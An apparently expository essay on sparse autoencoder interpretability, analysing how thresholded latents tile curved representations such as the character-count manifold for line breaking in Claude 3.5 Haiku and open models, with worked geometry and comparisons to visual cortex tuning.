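Two numbers are enough for this. Nothing in the model has to fire around noon and stay silent for the rest of the day. Take a latent whose encoder direction has length one and points at the angle $\theta_i$. The dot product of two vectors of length one is the cosine of the angle between them. The encoder subtracts a threshold $b$ from this cosine (its bias is $-b$) and applies ReLU:

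$$f_i(\theta) = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(\theta-\theta_i) - b\bigr).$$

This activation has one peak, of height $1-b$, where the input points the same way as the latent. It falls off equally on both sides and reaches zero at an angle of $\arccos b$, the half-width of the receptive field. A threshold of 0.5 gives a half-width of 60 degrees, and a threshold of 0.95 gives 18 degrees.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on a half-space, meaning every vector on one side of a flat boundary. In a plane, the boundary is a straight line, and the active region extends without limit on one side of it. A straight line cuts a single arc from a circle, so the latent fires on an arc because the circle curves back across the line, not because the latent tests whether the angle lies in an interval.

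The same reasoning works for other curves. Let $\mathbf{x}(t)$ be a point on a smooth curve, with $t$ the distance travelled along it, and let $\mathbf{w}$ be the latent's encoder direction. The activation has a peak at $t_0$ if

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}'(t_0) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}''(t_0) < 0.$$

The second derivative $\mathbf{x}''$ measures how sharply the curve bends, so the second condition fails if the curve doesn't bend. If all the vectors on the curve have length one and the latent's direction is $\mathbf{x}(t_0)$, the activation near the peak is about $1 - b - (t-t_0)^2/2$, regardless of the curve's shape elsewhere. Farther from the peak, a curve that turns back toward the latent's direction can produce a secondary peak.

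Dividing a half-width in degrees by the number of degrees the curve turns per unit gives the half-width in hours or characters. A half-width of 45 degrees spans 15 characters where the curve turns 3 degrees per character, and 30 where it turns 1.5. Gurnee and colleagues found that the latents for larger character counts have wider fields, as would happen if the curve turned fewer degrees per character at those counts.

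### Eight latents around the circle

If eight latents are spaced 45 degrees apart around a circle, each with a threshold of 0.707 (the cosine of 45 degrees), each latent's field extends exactly to the peaks of its two neighbours. Two latents are active at every angle except the eight peaks, where only one is.

Let the true angle be 10 degrees. The latent at 0 has an activation of $\cos 10° - 0.707 = 0.278$, and the latent at 45 degrees has $\cos 35° - 0.707 = 0.112$. The next nearest latent is 55 degrees away, where the cosine is only 0.574, so it stays off. If each decoder direction is the same as the encoder direction, the reconstruction is

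$$0.278\,(1,\,0) + 0.112\,(0.707,\,0.707) = (0.357,\ 0.079),$$

which points to 12.5 degrees. Averaging the two preferred angles, weighted by activation, gives nearly the same answer, 12.9.

An error of 2.5 degrees is close to the maximum for this arrangement, which is about 2.6 degrees. The error is zero at each peak and midway between peaks. Using only the most active latent would give an estimate of 0 degrees here, and that method can be wrong by as much as 22.5 degrees.

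The eight latents therefore overlap, and decoding them together is more accurate than using only the strongest one. Both are signs of a coarse code, yet here they appear without a population of tuned units. A model may also contain such a population, but these two signs cannot show that it does.

### Length, kinks and splines

The reconstruction's angle is nearly right, but its length is less accurate. At a latent's peak, only that latent is active, and the reconstruction has length 0.293. Midway between two peaks, both latents have an activation of 0.217, and the reconstruction has length 0.401, 37% more. Multiplying every decoder direction by about 2.73 gives the best fit to the original circle. The lengths then range from 0.80 at the peaks to 1.09 midway between them, and the average squared error is about 0.9% of the original vector's squared length.

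The shape resembles a spline, a curve made of simple pieces joined end to end. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, prove that the whole SAE is a function of this kind. As long as the same latents stay active, the SAE multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. When the set of active latents changes, it switches to another matrix and vector. For the two latents in the example, with directions $\mathbf{e}_1$ and $\mathbf{e}_2$, the piece is

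$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = (\mathbf{e}_1\mathbf{e}_1^{\top} + \mathbf{e}_2\mathbf{e}_2^{\top})\,\mathbf{x} - b\,(\mathbf{e}_1+\mathbf{e}_2).$$

Each piece of the reconstructed circle is thus a stretched and shifted arc, and neighbouring pieces meet at a latent's peak in a corner that points inward. The corners point outward in the simplest spline, which joins eight points on the circle with straight lines. Its distance from the centre is exact at those eight points and about 8% too short midway between them.

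Reconstructions from real models look similar. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the average activation for each character count from only ten latents. The result, which they compared to a spline approximation, followed the true curve closely, with mild kinks near the latents' decoder directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that adding latents one at a time fills in a manifold patch by patch, in a roughly piecewise-linear way.

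Changing the threshold can't correct both the angle and the length of the reconstruction. At a threshold of 0.834, the reconstruction is as long midway between the peaks as it is at them, and its length varies by only about 14% overall. But the fields are then so narrow that an input at 10 degrees activates only one latent and is decoded as 0 degrees.

Budd and colleagues give a general reason for such compromises. The most accurate piecewise affine function would fit each region separately, using the average of the data there and the directions in which the data varies most, but an SAE has to use the same decoder direction in every region where a latent is active. When they trained TopK SAEs on 100 points in three clusters, the SAEs had lower error than replacing each point with its cluster's average, but higher error than fitting a separate straight line to each cluster.

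If a JumpReLU encoder has no bias and uses 0.707 only as a cutoff, the active latents keep their full dot products. For an input at 10 degrees, these are 0.985 and 0.819, and the decoded angle is 20.3 degrees. The activations also jump at the edge of the field instead of fading out. A JumpReLU latent can have a bias as well as a cutoff, and it needs something like the bias to interpolate well.

### When a latent is a radial basis function

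A radial basis function works from a distance and a latent from a dot product, but the two are related. For an input of length $r$ at distance $d$ from an encoder direction $\mathbf{e}_i$ of length one,

$$d^2 = \|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{e}_i\|^2 = r^2 + 1 - 2\,\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{e}_i.$$

Solving for the dot product and putting it into the encoder gives

$$f_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{r^2 + 1 - d^2}{2} - b\right).$$

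If every input has the same length, $r$ is a constant and the activation depends on distance alone. The latent is then exactly a radial basis function. On the unit circle it becomes

$$f_i = \max\left(0,\ 1 - b - \frac{d^2}{2}\right),$$

an upside-down parabola that reaches zero at a distance of $\sqrt{2(1-b)}$. A Gaussian has a similar hump but never quite reaches zero.

The part of the activation that carries the quantity must itself have constant length. Transformers repeatedly normalise the length of the whole vector, but the share of it that lies in any one plane can still vary from token to token. Other features must also add either nothing or a constant amount to the dot product.

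When the length does vary, the latent fires if $r\cos(\theta-\theta_i)$ exceeds $b$, so the half-width becomes

$$\arccos\left(\frac{b}{r}\right).$$

The field widens toward 90 degrees as the input gets longer. The table shows how the eight latents change with input length when the true angle is fixed at 10 degrees.

| Length of input | Half-width of each field | Latents active | Decoded angle |
|---|---|---|---|
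| 0.75 | 19.5° | 1 | 0° |
| 1 | 45° | 2 | 12.5° |
| 1.5 | 61.9° | 3 | 11.8° |
| 2 | 69.3° | 3 | 8.8° |

Below a length of 0.707 no latent fires. At 0.75 there are gaps of about 6 degrees between neighbouring fields.

A latent is no longer a radial basis function under these conditions, because two inputs at the same distance from it can produce different activations. For a latent at 0 degrees, an input of length 1 at 45 degrees and an input of length 1.765 at 0 degrees are both 0.765 away, but the first produces an activation of zero and the second produces 1.058.

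Gurnee and colleagues treat the length of the activation's projection onto the character-count subspace as the model's confidence in its count. If they are right, a count latent should respond to a narrower range of counts on tokens where the model is less confident, unless another part of the encoder compensates.

TopK dictionaries partly avoid the problem, because they rank latents against one another and have no fixed threshold. Budd and colleagues show that this ranking is always a comparison of distances. Let $c_i$ be the encoder bias and $\mathbf{w}_i$ the encoder direction of latent $i$. Then

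$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + c_i = \tfrac12\bigl(\|\mathbf{x}\|^2 - \|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{w}_i\|^2 + \alpha_i\bigr), \qquad \alpha_i = 2c_i + \|\mathbf{w}_i\|^2.$$

The term $\|\mathbf{x}\|^2$ is the same for all latents, so it does not affect their ranking. With $k=2$, each of the eight latents would keep a half-width of 45 degrees at every input length. Their activations would still grow with length, and in a real dictionary the eight latents would compete for the $k$ places with latents for everything else in the text.

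An SAE's encoder can also measure distance directly. Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE whose encoder computes the squared distance from the input to each of a set of learned points and favours the nearest ones. They tested it on clusters of points in a plane, some of which no straight line could separate from the rest. On such a cluster, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had F1 scores of at most 0.5, where 1 means that a latent fires on all of the cluster and nothing else. SpaDE's best latent scored 1. SpaDE latents resemble Moody and Darken's units much more closely than ordinary SAE latents do.

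### The same threshold in visual cortex

Neuroscientists call the widening the iceberg effect. A cell in the visual cortex fires when its membrane potential crosses a threshold, so its firing shows only the tip of a broader response. *Inhibition, Spike Threshold, and Stimulus Selectivity in Primary Visual Cortex* (Priebe and Ferster, 2008) reviews recordings from cats in which orientation tuning was about three times narrower in the firing rate than in the membrane potential. The threshold accounts for much of these cells' selectivity, as it does for a latent's.

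The simple threshold model also predicts that a stronger image will lift more of the response above the threshold and broaden the tuning, as $\arccos(b/r)$ describes. But in real cells the tuning width changes little with contrast, though it isn't perfectly constant. Nowak and Barone (2009), in *Contrast Adaptation Contributes to Contrast-Invariance of Orientation Tuning of Primate V1 Cells*, flashed gratings at marmosets for a fifth of a second, too briefly for the cells to adapt, and found somewhat narrower tuning at medium contrast.

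Priebe and Ferster explain most of the constancy by noise. The membrane potential fluctuates from trial to trial, so a cell sometimes fires even when its average potential is below the threshold. Averaged over trials, the firing rate follows a power law that starts from the resting potential:

$$R = k\,[V - V_{\text{rest}}]_+^{\,p}, \qquad p \text{ usually between 2.5 and 5}.$$

A power law with exponent $p$ narrows a tuning curve without a fixed cutoff. Doubling the input at every orientation multiplies the whole output curve by $2^p$, so its shape stays the same. This doesn't fully account for cells that also receive some input at the wrong orientation. For those cells, Priebe and Ferster add that the fluctuations are larger at low contrast, by 38% on average in 52 cells.

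Another way to keep the width constant is to raise the threshold in proportion to the input, so that $b/r$ doesn't change. Inhibition that grows with contrast would do this. *Mean field theory for a balanced hypercolumn model of orientation selectivity* analyses a simulated cortical network and derives a tuning curve with the same thresholded-cosine shape as a latent's, but with a width that doesn't depend on contrast. In the model in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, competition between cells to represent an image can also keep their tuning widths nearly constant across contrasts, possibly because the cells inhibit each other more strongly as contrast rises.

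A ReLU or JumpReLU encoder has neither remedy, because it computes every latent in one step, with a fixed threshold and no inhibition between latents. Any family of tuned latents can therefore be checked fairly directly by sorting the inputs by the length of their projection onto the curve's subspace and testing whether the fields widen according to $\arccos(b/r)$.

Noise affects the shape of a tuning curve because each point on the curve is an average. In the eight-latent example, if the rest of the text shifts the dot product with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average activation at the edge of a field is 0.04 instead of zero. This smooths the sharp corner at the edge, so even a hard threshold produces the smooth, hill-shaped curve that researchers look for.

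### Four latents are enough

A circle doesn't need eight latents. Four will do, pointing along the positive and negative halves of the two axes, with a threshold of zero. Their activations are $\max(0, x_1)$, $\max(0, -x_1)$, $\max(0, x_2)$ and $\max(0, -x_2)$. Since

$$\max(0, x_1) - \max(0, -x_1) = x_1,$$

and likewise for $x_2$, the decoder recovers every point exactly. Each latent has a half-width of 90 degrees, and the four have the same tuning curves as the cricket's four wind-sensitive cells.

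These four latents also work at any length, because a threshold of zero keeps the ratio $b/r$ at zero. With the eight latents, doubling the length of the input at 10 degrees makes the reconstruction about six times as long, so no single scaling of the decoder gives both reconstructions the right length. This difference may be why the SAEs that Michaud and colleagues trained on shells of varying radius stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension.

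Rebuilding a point on a circle of fixed radius takes activations that sum to 1.27 on average with the four latents, 1.05 with the eight (rescaled as above), and 1 with a latent that points exactly at it. A penalty on this sum therefore favours more and narrower latents. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) shows that adding latents to an idealised dictionary with decoder directions of length one divides the data more finely among them, until each ray of data has its own latent.

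### Straight lines give ramps

Suppose instead that a model represented the character count $s$ along a straight line, as $\mathbf{x} = s\mathbf{u}$ for some fixed direction $\mathbf{u}$. The encoder's dot product would be proportional to $s$, and every latent would have the form

$$f_i(s) = \max(0,\ a_i s - b_i).$$

The latent's activation is a ramp in the character count. With $a_i = 1$ and $b_i = 40$, it is zero up to a count of 40, then rises steadily to 110 at a count of 150. A negative $a_i$ gives a ramp that falls as the count grows. No direction and threshold can make a latent fire only between 35 and 55 characters.

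There are two exceptions. First, in a TopK dictionary, a steeper ramp can overtake a shallower one and push it out of the top $k$, so a latent may be active only over an interval. Its activation is still linear within that interval and ends in a sudden drop. Second, if all the vectors are rescaled to the same length before encoding, a straight line that misses the origin becomes an arc of up to 180 degrees, and a latent's activation can peak along that arc.

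The count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku have hill-shaped tuning curves, not ramps, which agrees with the bend that Gurnee and colleagues found in the average activations without using a dictionary. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-breaking study on models with public weights and also found SAE latents with hill-shaped tuning to position rather than simple linear trends, so the counts in those models probably don't lie along a straight line either.

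## The view that tuned latents truly describe the model's code

A bent curve and a threshold are enough to produce hill-shaped tuning curves, so the curves alone can't show that a model works with tuned units. Gurnee and colleagues also have other evidence for the latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found latents for every important step of a task that the model does well, and used them to identify a mechanism they had failed to find without a dictionary.

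### A task that requires counting

The task is to continue text with a fixed line width, as in old emails, source code and court rulings. When the next word would not fit on the line, the model should predict a line break. Tokens come with no character counts, and the width is not written anywhere in the text. Each earlier line break shows only that the word before it fitted on the line and the word after it did not.

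Gurnee and colleagues give an example with lines of at most 50 characters. The last line has 42 characters so far and stops just before the name of a chemical element. Tin would fit, bringing the line to 46 characters, but aluminum would bring it to 51, so the model should break the line first. The model needs the count so far, the line width, the difference between them, and the length of a word it has not yet produced. Haiku usually predicts the breaks correctly by the third line at every width the researchers tried, from 15 to 150 characters.

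To find out how the model predicts line breaks, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents raise or lower which others on a particular prompt. Latents for the lengths of single tokens feed latents for the character count and the line width, which feed latents for the number of characters remaining. These and latents for the likely next word then feed latents that predict a line break. The latents form a chain from input to output in an order that makes sense for the task, and such a chain is much better evidence about a computation than a set of tuning curves.

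### Ten latents for 150 counts

The latents are among the 10 million in a weakly causal crosscoder, a design described in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024). Each latent's encoder reads the residual stream at one layer, and its decoder reconstructs that layer and all later ones. This avoids duplicate latents; in one hypothetical example, three concepts that persist through several layers need 13 latents if every layer has its own SAE, but only three in an ideal crosscoder.

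Lindsey and colleagues point out that this simplification is risky because the causal description a crosscoder provides probably differs from the model's. A concept reaches layer 10 of the model by passing through all the layers before it, whereas a latent from layer 1 can act on layer 10 directly in the crosscoder's graph.

The two count latents active on the last word of the aluminum example have ranges that overlap between 45 and 55 characters. The count at that word was 42, so those ranges are only approximate. A search of the whole dictionary then found a family of ten count latents. Usually two are active at a given count, and sometimes three. As the count grows, one latent's activation falls while the next one's rises, both roughly following a sine curve, much like neighbouring latents on a circle.

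Gurnee and colleagues compared this family with the curve of average activations, which they had computed without the dictionary. Most of the curve lies in a six-dimensional space they call the character count subspace. Its axes are the first six principal components of the 150 averages, the perpendicular directions that capture the most variance. In this subspace, the path rebuilt from the ten latents ran close to the true curve, so ten latents, with interpolation between them, can approximate the 150 averages.

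The researchers also trained 150 logistic probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to the model's activations, one for each character count. Together, the probes give a probability for every possible count. Their root mean squared error was five characters. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the representation itself is noisy, which would fit the latents' broad fields.

The size of that error also suggests how many latents the curve needs. Ten evenly spaced peaks would be 15 characters apart, and rounding every count to the nearest peak would give a typical error of 4.3 characters, slightly less than the probes' error. A dictionary with far more latents along the curve would therefore divide it into steps smaller than the probes can resolve. The real peaks aren't evenly spaced, so this is only a rough check, but ten is a reasonable number.

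### Why a good linear fit does not show a line

The linear regression accounts for 98.5% of the variance in the true count ($R^2 = 0.985$). A fit this good does not require a straight line, since a curve that bends as far as a half circle can also produce it.

Place 150 counts at equal distances along a half circle, with no noise. Count 1 is at an angle of −90 degrees, count 150 is at 90 degrees, and the count at angle $\theta$ has the coordinates $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The regression looks for the weighted sum of the two coordinates that best predicts the count. The cosine is the same at $\theta$ and $-\theta$, so it gets a weight of zero and the prediction depends only on the sine. Its accuracy is

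$$R^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_c \theta_c \sin\theta_c\right)^2}{\sum_c \theta_c^2\ \sum_c \sin^2\theta_c} \approx 0.985.$$

This figure matches Haiku's by coincidence, since Haiku's curve is noisy and has a different shape. But a curve can turn through 180 degrees and a straight line can still fit it this well in a regression.

The difference between the curve and the line matters most for neighbouring counts. On the half circle, every count is equally far from the next. Along the regression's axis, 149 and 150 are about 95 times closer together than 75 and 76. If the model had only that axis, a little noise would make neighbouring counts at either end of the range impossible to tell apart.

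Principal components distinguish the two cases better. If the averages lie on a line, the first component explains all of the variance between them. If they lie on the half circle, it explains 84%, and the second explains the rest. Haiku's averages need six components to explain 95% of the variance, which rules out a line.

A low $R^2$ can also mislead, because it may only mean that the curve bends a lot. If the counts lie around a full circle, the best linear fit has an $R^2$ of only about 0.61, even though every count has its own point and there is no noise.

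### Two descriptions of the same count

Gurnee and colleagues describe the character count in four ways, which they regard as complementary views of one object.

| Description | How it gives the count | What it was most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Ten latents | Which latents are active, and how strongly | Getting oriented |
| Six-dimensional subspace | Where the activation's projection falls | Interventions |
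| Curve in that subspace | The nearest point on the curve | Following how the model builds and uses the count |
| 150 probes | A probability for each count | Analysing attention heads |

Their duality claim concerns the latents and the curve. Let $\gamma(c)$ be the point on the curve for count $c$, let $f_i(c)$ be the activation of latent $i$ there, and let $\mathbf{d}_i$ be the latent's decoder direction. Up to a constant offset,

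$$\gamma(c) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{10} f_i(c)\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

Someone who knows either the latents' activations or the point on the curve can therefore work out the other. Within any one stretch of the curve, the activations of the two or three active latents serve as local coordinates. In the earlier example of eight latents on a circle of radius 1, two neighbouring latents have activations of 0.278 and 0.112, in that order, only at an angle of 10 degrees from the first.

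Either description is therefore complete, apart from the reconstruction error. Gurnee and colleagues extend the claim to computation. Some of Haiku's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, compare the character count with the line width. One can describe such a head by listing how strongly each count latent interacts with each width latent, or by describing how the head twists one curve to line up with the other.

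The claim is qualified, since its proponents write that latents can "sometimes" be redescribed as a manifold and call the latents' coordinates approximate. However, they expect that the geometric structures models learn will generally allow both a global description and a local, discrete one.

### The complexity tax

Two descriptions can have the same content and very different lengths. If there are ten latents for the count and ten for the line width, describing how a head compares them takes a table of 100 numbers. The table has a simple pattern, because the comparison depends mainly on the difference between count and width, but a reader would have to notice that. The geometric description gives the pattern directly: the head lines up each count with a slightly larger width.

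Gurnee and colleagues hold that latents and attribution graphs "may provide a true description of model computation", which researchers can find automatically by training a dictionary. They regard any true and understandable description of a language model as hard to get, and they do not consider it a mistake to stop at the latents. But when a simpler structure exists, the description in terms of latents is longer than it needs to be, and they call this extra length a complexity tax. Stopping at the latents is then like having a correct table of values for a function without knowing the formula.

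Curves have their own drawbacks, since finding one takes researchers a lot of time and requires a variable whose value they can work out for every input. A short program can count the characters in a line, but no program can assign a number to most of what a passage is about, and it may not be clear which variables to use. Even in the line-breaking study, the researchers had only the latents to describe the steps that involve meaning, such as choosing the next word. So the latents describe the whole computation, and the curves replace the parts of that description that involve counting.

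The argument that tuned latents truly describe the model's code therefore makes two claims, that the latents reproduce the count almost completely and that they fit into a chain of steps that explains the model's output. The first claim is well supported for averages. The second depends on how far one trusts the attribution graph, and Lindsey and colleagues considered it an open question how to check such graphs against the model.

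### Why the latents came first

Gurnee and colleagues began the project without a dictionary, partly to test whether they needed one. They trained probes and tried patching, which means copying activations from one prompt into another to see what changes. This approach worked badly, and they later identified three reasons why.

The researchers had not separated the character count from the line width, so some of their probes targeted a mixture of the two. They also looked for the line width on the wrong tokens, because they had not expected the model to represent it only on the line-break tokens. And they began with one-dimensional linear regression, which can succeed on a curved representation without showing that it is curved.

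The dictionary solved the first two problems. On the aluminum prompt, the attribution graph connected earlier line breaks directly to the prediction of the next one. The researchers then asked which latents made an attention head attend to the previous line break. The top latents were one for lines of 40 to 60 characters on the earlier token's side and one for a count of 35 to 50 on the current token's side. The researchers looked for a curve only after they saw that several count latents were often active at once with different strengths, which made them suspect that the latents were dividing up something continuous.

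This history is good evidence that dictionaries are useful for discovery, but weaker evidence that the latents are the units of the model's code. The researchers would have found a real curve just as well if an SAE had merely placed latents along it, because those latents would also respond to the right variables on the right tokens.

The researchers could not work out the latents' role from the dictionary alone. At first they saw dozens of latents that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and reading the passages that activated them did not show how they differed. The differences became clear only when the researchers tested the latents on text they had wrapped themselves.

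Another family in the same model is easy to mislabel. Its latents respond after a line that ended early, and each prefers a different amount of unused space. That amount is useful information because the word that starts the new line was probably too long to fit there. Someone who skimmed the examples would call them line-break latents.

### Where the case is weaker

The ten latents came from a search by character count, which can't show that the latents divide the text by that count. Some latents also respond to line width, so grouping the ten into a neat family depends partly on ignoring the width.

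The close reconstruction is also of averaged activations. The probes' error of five characters suggests that a single token's activation often lies some distance along the curve from the position for its true count. Averaging over many tokens removes most of this scatter, along with variation unrelated to the count. Gurnee and colleagues show that the ten latents reproduce the average path very well. This does not show how well the latents reproduce the count-related part of a single activation, and the model has to use single activations to break each line.

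A more basic problem with inferring truth from completeness is that many descriptions are complete. The 150 probes also give the count, but nobody would call them the model's own units, because the researchers chose to train one for each count. Twenty latents covering the same curve would be about as complete as the ten. Bhalla and colleagues argue that a dictionary that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, so good reconstruction doesn't show whether the dictionary organises that geometry in a useful way. They also argue that several tilings of one manifold can be equally valid, which would explain why dictionaries from different training runs often contain different latents.

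Completeness therefore supports this view only alongside some reason to prefer these ten latents. Gurnee and colleagues offer one. They call the tiling "in some sense canonical" because crosscoders of different sizes learned latents with similar fields. Another would be evidence that changing a single latent has the predicted effect, but their interventions on the count moved the activation within the subspace rather than changing the activity of individual latents. A canonical tiling would also answer whether a curve has a privileged basis, a question that Olah, a co-author, had left open in Anthropic's 2024 update.

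The latents for token length fit the duality claim less well. In the first layer, Gurnee and colleagues found latents for short, medium and long tokens, with some overlap, but none of them fires on certain common tokens. The researchers suspect that the dictionary has a separate latent for each of these tokens, and that this latent has partly absorbed the information about length. The average embeddings for each length still trace a roughly circular path without gaps, even though the family of tuned latents has them. The dictionary as a whole could still describe token length completely, but only by including latents that appear to be about particular words.

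Haiku builds up the count over several layers, which also complicates reading it from crosscoder latents. Five attention heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. A latent in a weakly causal crosscoder gets its activation from a single layer and keeps it in all later ones. If the model's count improves after that layer, the latent's activation stays the same, and only latents with later encoders can reflect the improvement.

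### Position latents in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so it matters whether other researchers can find the same thing in other models. In February 2026, Viacheslav Sinii and Nikita Balagansky of T-Tech looked for it in several families of open models. They took 1,000 web documents without line breaks, wrapped them all to 150 characters, and labelled each token with the number of characters since the last break. They tested how often the models predicted the breaks and how well a linear probe could recover the position in the line at each layer.

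| Model | Correct line breaks | Best layer for the probe | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not given | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (range for family) | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
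| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (range for family) | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

Size does not explain which models can do the task. The largest GPT-2 model gets 19.7% of line breaks right, while the much smaller Pythia-410m gets 63.8%. Sinii and Balagansky think the models' training data matters more, particularly how much formatted text it contained.

The probe's $R^2$ is a poor guide to the behaviour. Pythia-160m has a slightly higher $R^2$ than Pythia-410m but predicts far fewer breaks, and Gemma-3-4B has a low $R^2$ although its family does well. The shape of the curve may be part of the reason. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average activations, plotted on their first two components, loop around about once per line, turning in the same direction at 99.2% of steps. A linear fit to a plain circle would reach an $R^2$ of only 0.61, so Llama's 0.791 need not mean that it counts badly.

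Researchers at T-Tech also examined public SAEs for three of the models. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation varied with position and found many with hill-shaped tuning. One latent in a Llama-3.1-8B SAE, which has about 131,000 latents, peaks near position 62, and one in a Gemma-2-9B SAE peaks near 69. In each model, the peaks of the 20 highest-ranked latents cover almost the whole line. Sinii and Balagansky interpret this as a distributed bank of position-tuned latents rather than a single counter.

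The GPT-2 results weaken that interpretation. Its top 20 latents also have peaks across almost the whole line, although the model rarely predicts a line break correctly. Their tuning is messier and more concentrated near the ends. Picking the 20 latents that vary most with position and then finding that they peak at different positions is a weak test. The models that can do the task have cleaner curves than GPT-2, but the spread of the peaks doesn't distinguish them from it.

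T-Tech then compared the path of the average activations with its projection onto the space that the chosen latents span. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the two paths nearly coincide in the first five principal components, while for GPT-2 there are visible gaps between them. The close match in Llama and Gemma is a good sign that their latents span the space the curve lies in. Unlike the test that Gurnee and colleagues ran, however, this projection ignores how active each latent is, so a set of latents could span the right space without their activations giving usable coordinates on the curve.

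The fixed width also makes it hard to tell which quantity a latent tracks. If every line has room for 150 characters, the number of characters already in the line and the number remaining always add up to about 150. A latent that peaks at 62 characters into the line might equally be tuned to 88 characters before the end. Haiku has a different family of latents for each quantity, and the researchers could separate them because they had varied the width. The open models contain latents tuned to something like position in the line, along a curved path, but it is unclear which of the two quantities these latents track.

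### Labels that miss the count

Public SAEs often come with automatic labels. To write one, a language model reads passages in which a latent is active and briefly describes what they have in common. T-Tech found that the labels for the position latents sounded plausible but often missed their role in counting, which was visible only in the tuning curves.

Gurnee and colleagues had the same difficulty when they read the examples themselves, probably because position in a line is hard to see in an excerpt. The passages that activate a latent may happen to share a topic or format, which is much more noticeable than the fact that each highlighted word comes about 60 characters after a line break.

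Labels can also fail in a milder way, by being accurate but incomplete. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an article from Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work of Bhalla and colleagues, gives the example of temperature in Llama-3.1-8B. One latent at the cold end of the manifold has the label "Cold weather and its effects", and one at the other end has a label about extreme heat. Neither label indicates that the two latents belong to one continuous scale.

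Gurnee and colleagues see this as a problem with the labels, and expect better ones from AI agents that can run their own tests. This fits their view, since a description can be true even if its parts are hard to name. Bhalla and colleagues think the problem is with the latents. In their account, a latent that covers one patch of a manifold has no meaning that anyone could recover by studying it alone, and a labeller that tries may invent one.

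## The view that the curve is real and the tiles come from the dictionary

Bhalla and colleagues think a latent covering one patch of a manifold means little by itself because the model represents the whole curve. In their view, the dictionary cuts the curve into patches because it can only combine straight directions. If so, the number and width of the patches should depend on the dictionary's size, sparsity and encoder. Several groups have tested this on artificial data with exactly known contents.

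### Tiles on a bare circle

In the simplest case, Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on a circle. No language model produced its points, so there were no tuned units for an SAE to recover, yet SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents all tiled it. Each latent fired on a narrower arc in the SAEs that had more latents.

The third SAE divided the circle into 24 tiles because it had 24 latents and using all of them lowered its loss slightly. The number doesn't reflect a structure in the data, since a circle has no natural number of parts. On hollow spheres with more dimensions, adding latents kept lowering the loss up to even larger numbers of latents, in some cases past 10,000.

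Michaud and colleagues worry that tiling of this kind uses up latents that could have gone to rarer features. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of activations in which feature $i$ is present, and let $L_i(n_i)$ be the loss on that feature when it gets $n_i$ latents. Under some simplifying assumptions, the best dictionary of $N$ latents minimizes

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

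A feature that is either present or absent needs one latent and gains nothing from a second. A manifold whose loss keeps falling as $n^{-\beta}$ can always use another. If every feature is a manifold of this kind, the best allocation is

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

For hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, they measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05. A manifold that occurs twice as often as another would then get about 1.9 times as many latents. The number of tiles would mostly reflect how common a quantity is in the training text, and would be a poor guide to how finely the model distinguishes its values. In one simulation, a single very common manifold took so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million found only 3 million features.

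### Points of varying length

The tiling stopped for both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs when the points varied in length between 0.5 and 2. About two latents per dimension were then enough, probably a pair pointing in opposite directions along each axis.

This matters because real features vary in intensity, so their vectors should vary in length. Michaud and colleagues call it arguably their most important observation, and it is their best argument that real SAEs do not waste latents on manifolds. They leave the question open because nobody knows how often a language model's true features occur or what shape its manifolds have.

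The ten character-count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku tile the count curve, despite any variation in length along it. Only two or three are active at a time, and different ones become active as the count rises. The curve lies mostly in six dimensions, so opposed pairs would give a similar number of latents, 12, but about six would be active at almost every count, one from each pair. Perhaps the latents tile the curve because its lengths vary much less than fourfold, or because its ripples change the best solution. Michaud and colleagues say they are unsure what effect ripples would have.

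They also looked for signs of very fine tiling in real dictionaries. If many latents are packed closely along one curve, their decoder directions should be nearly parallel. In public SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B, few latents had such a close neighbour. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose cosine similarity to their nearest neighbour was above 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined closely, all those neighbours had stopped firing.

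This is decent evidence against extreme tiling but little evidence against ordinary tiling, since a family of ten latents would go unnoticed. Eight latents spaced evenly around a circle have a cosine of only 0.71 with their neighbours, and it takes 26 to exceed 0.97.

### What it would take to capture a manifold

Bhalla and colleagues define success first and then ask how real SAEs fall short of it. Suppose a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ lies in a space of $k_{\mathcal{M}}$ dimensions. A dictionary captures it, to within an error $\varepsilon$, if some fixed set $S$ of at most $k_{\mathcal{M}}$ latents reconstructs every point:

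$$\Bigl\|\mathbf{x} - \sum_{i\in S} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Bigr\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for all } \mathbf{x}\in\mathcal{M}.$$

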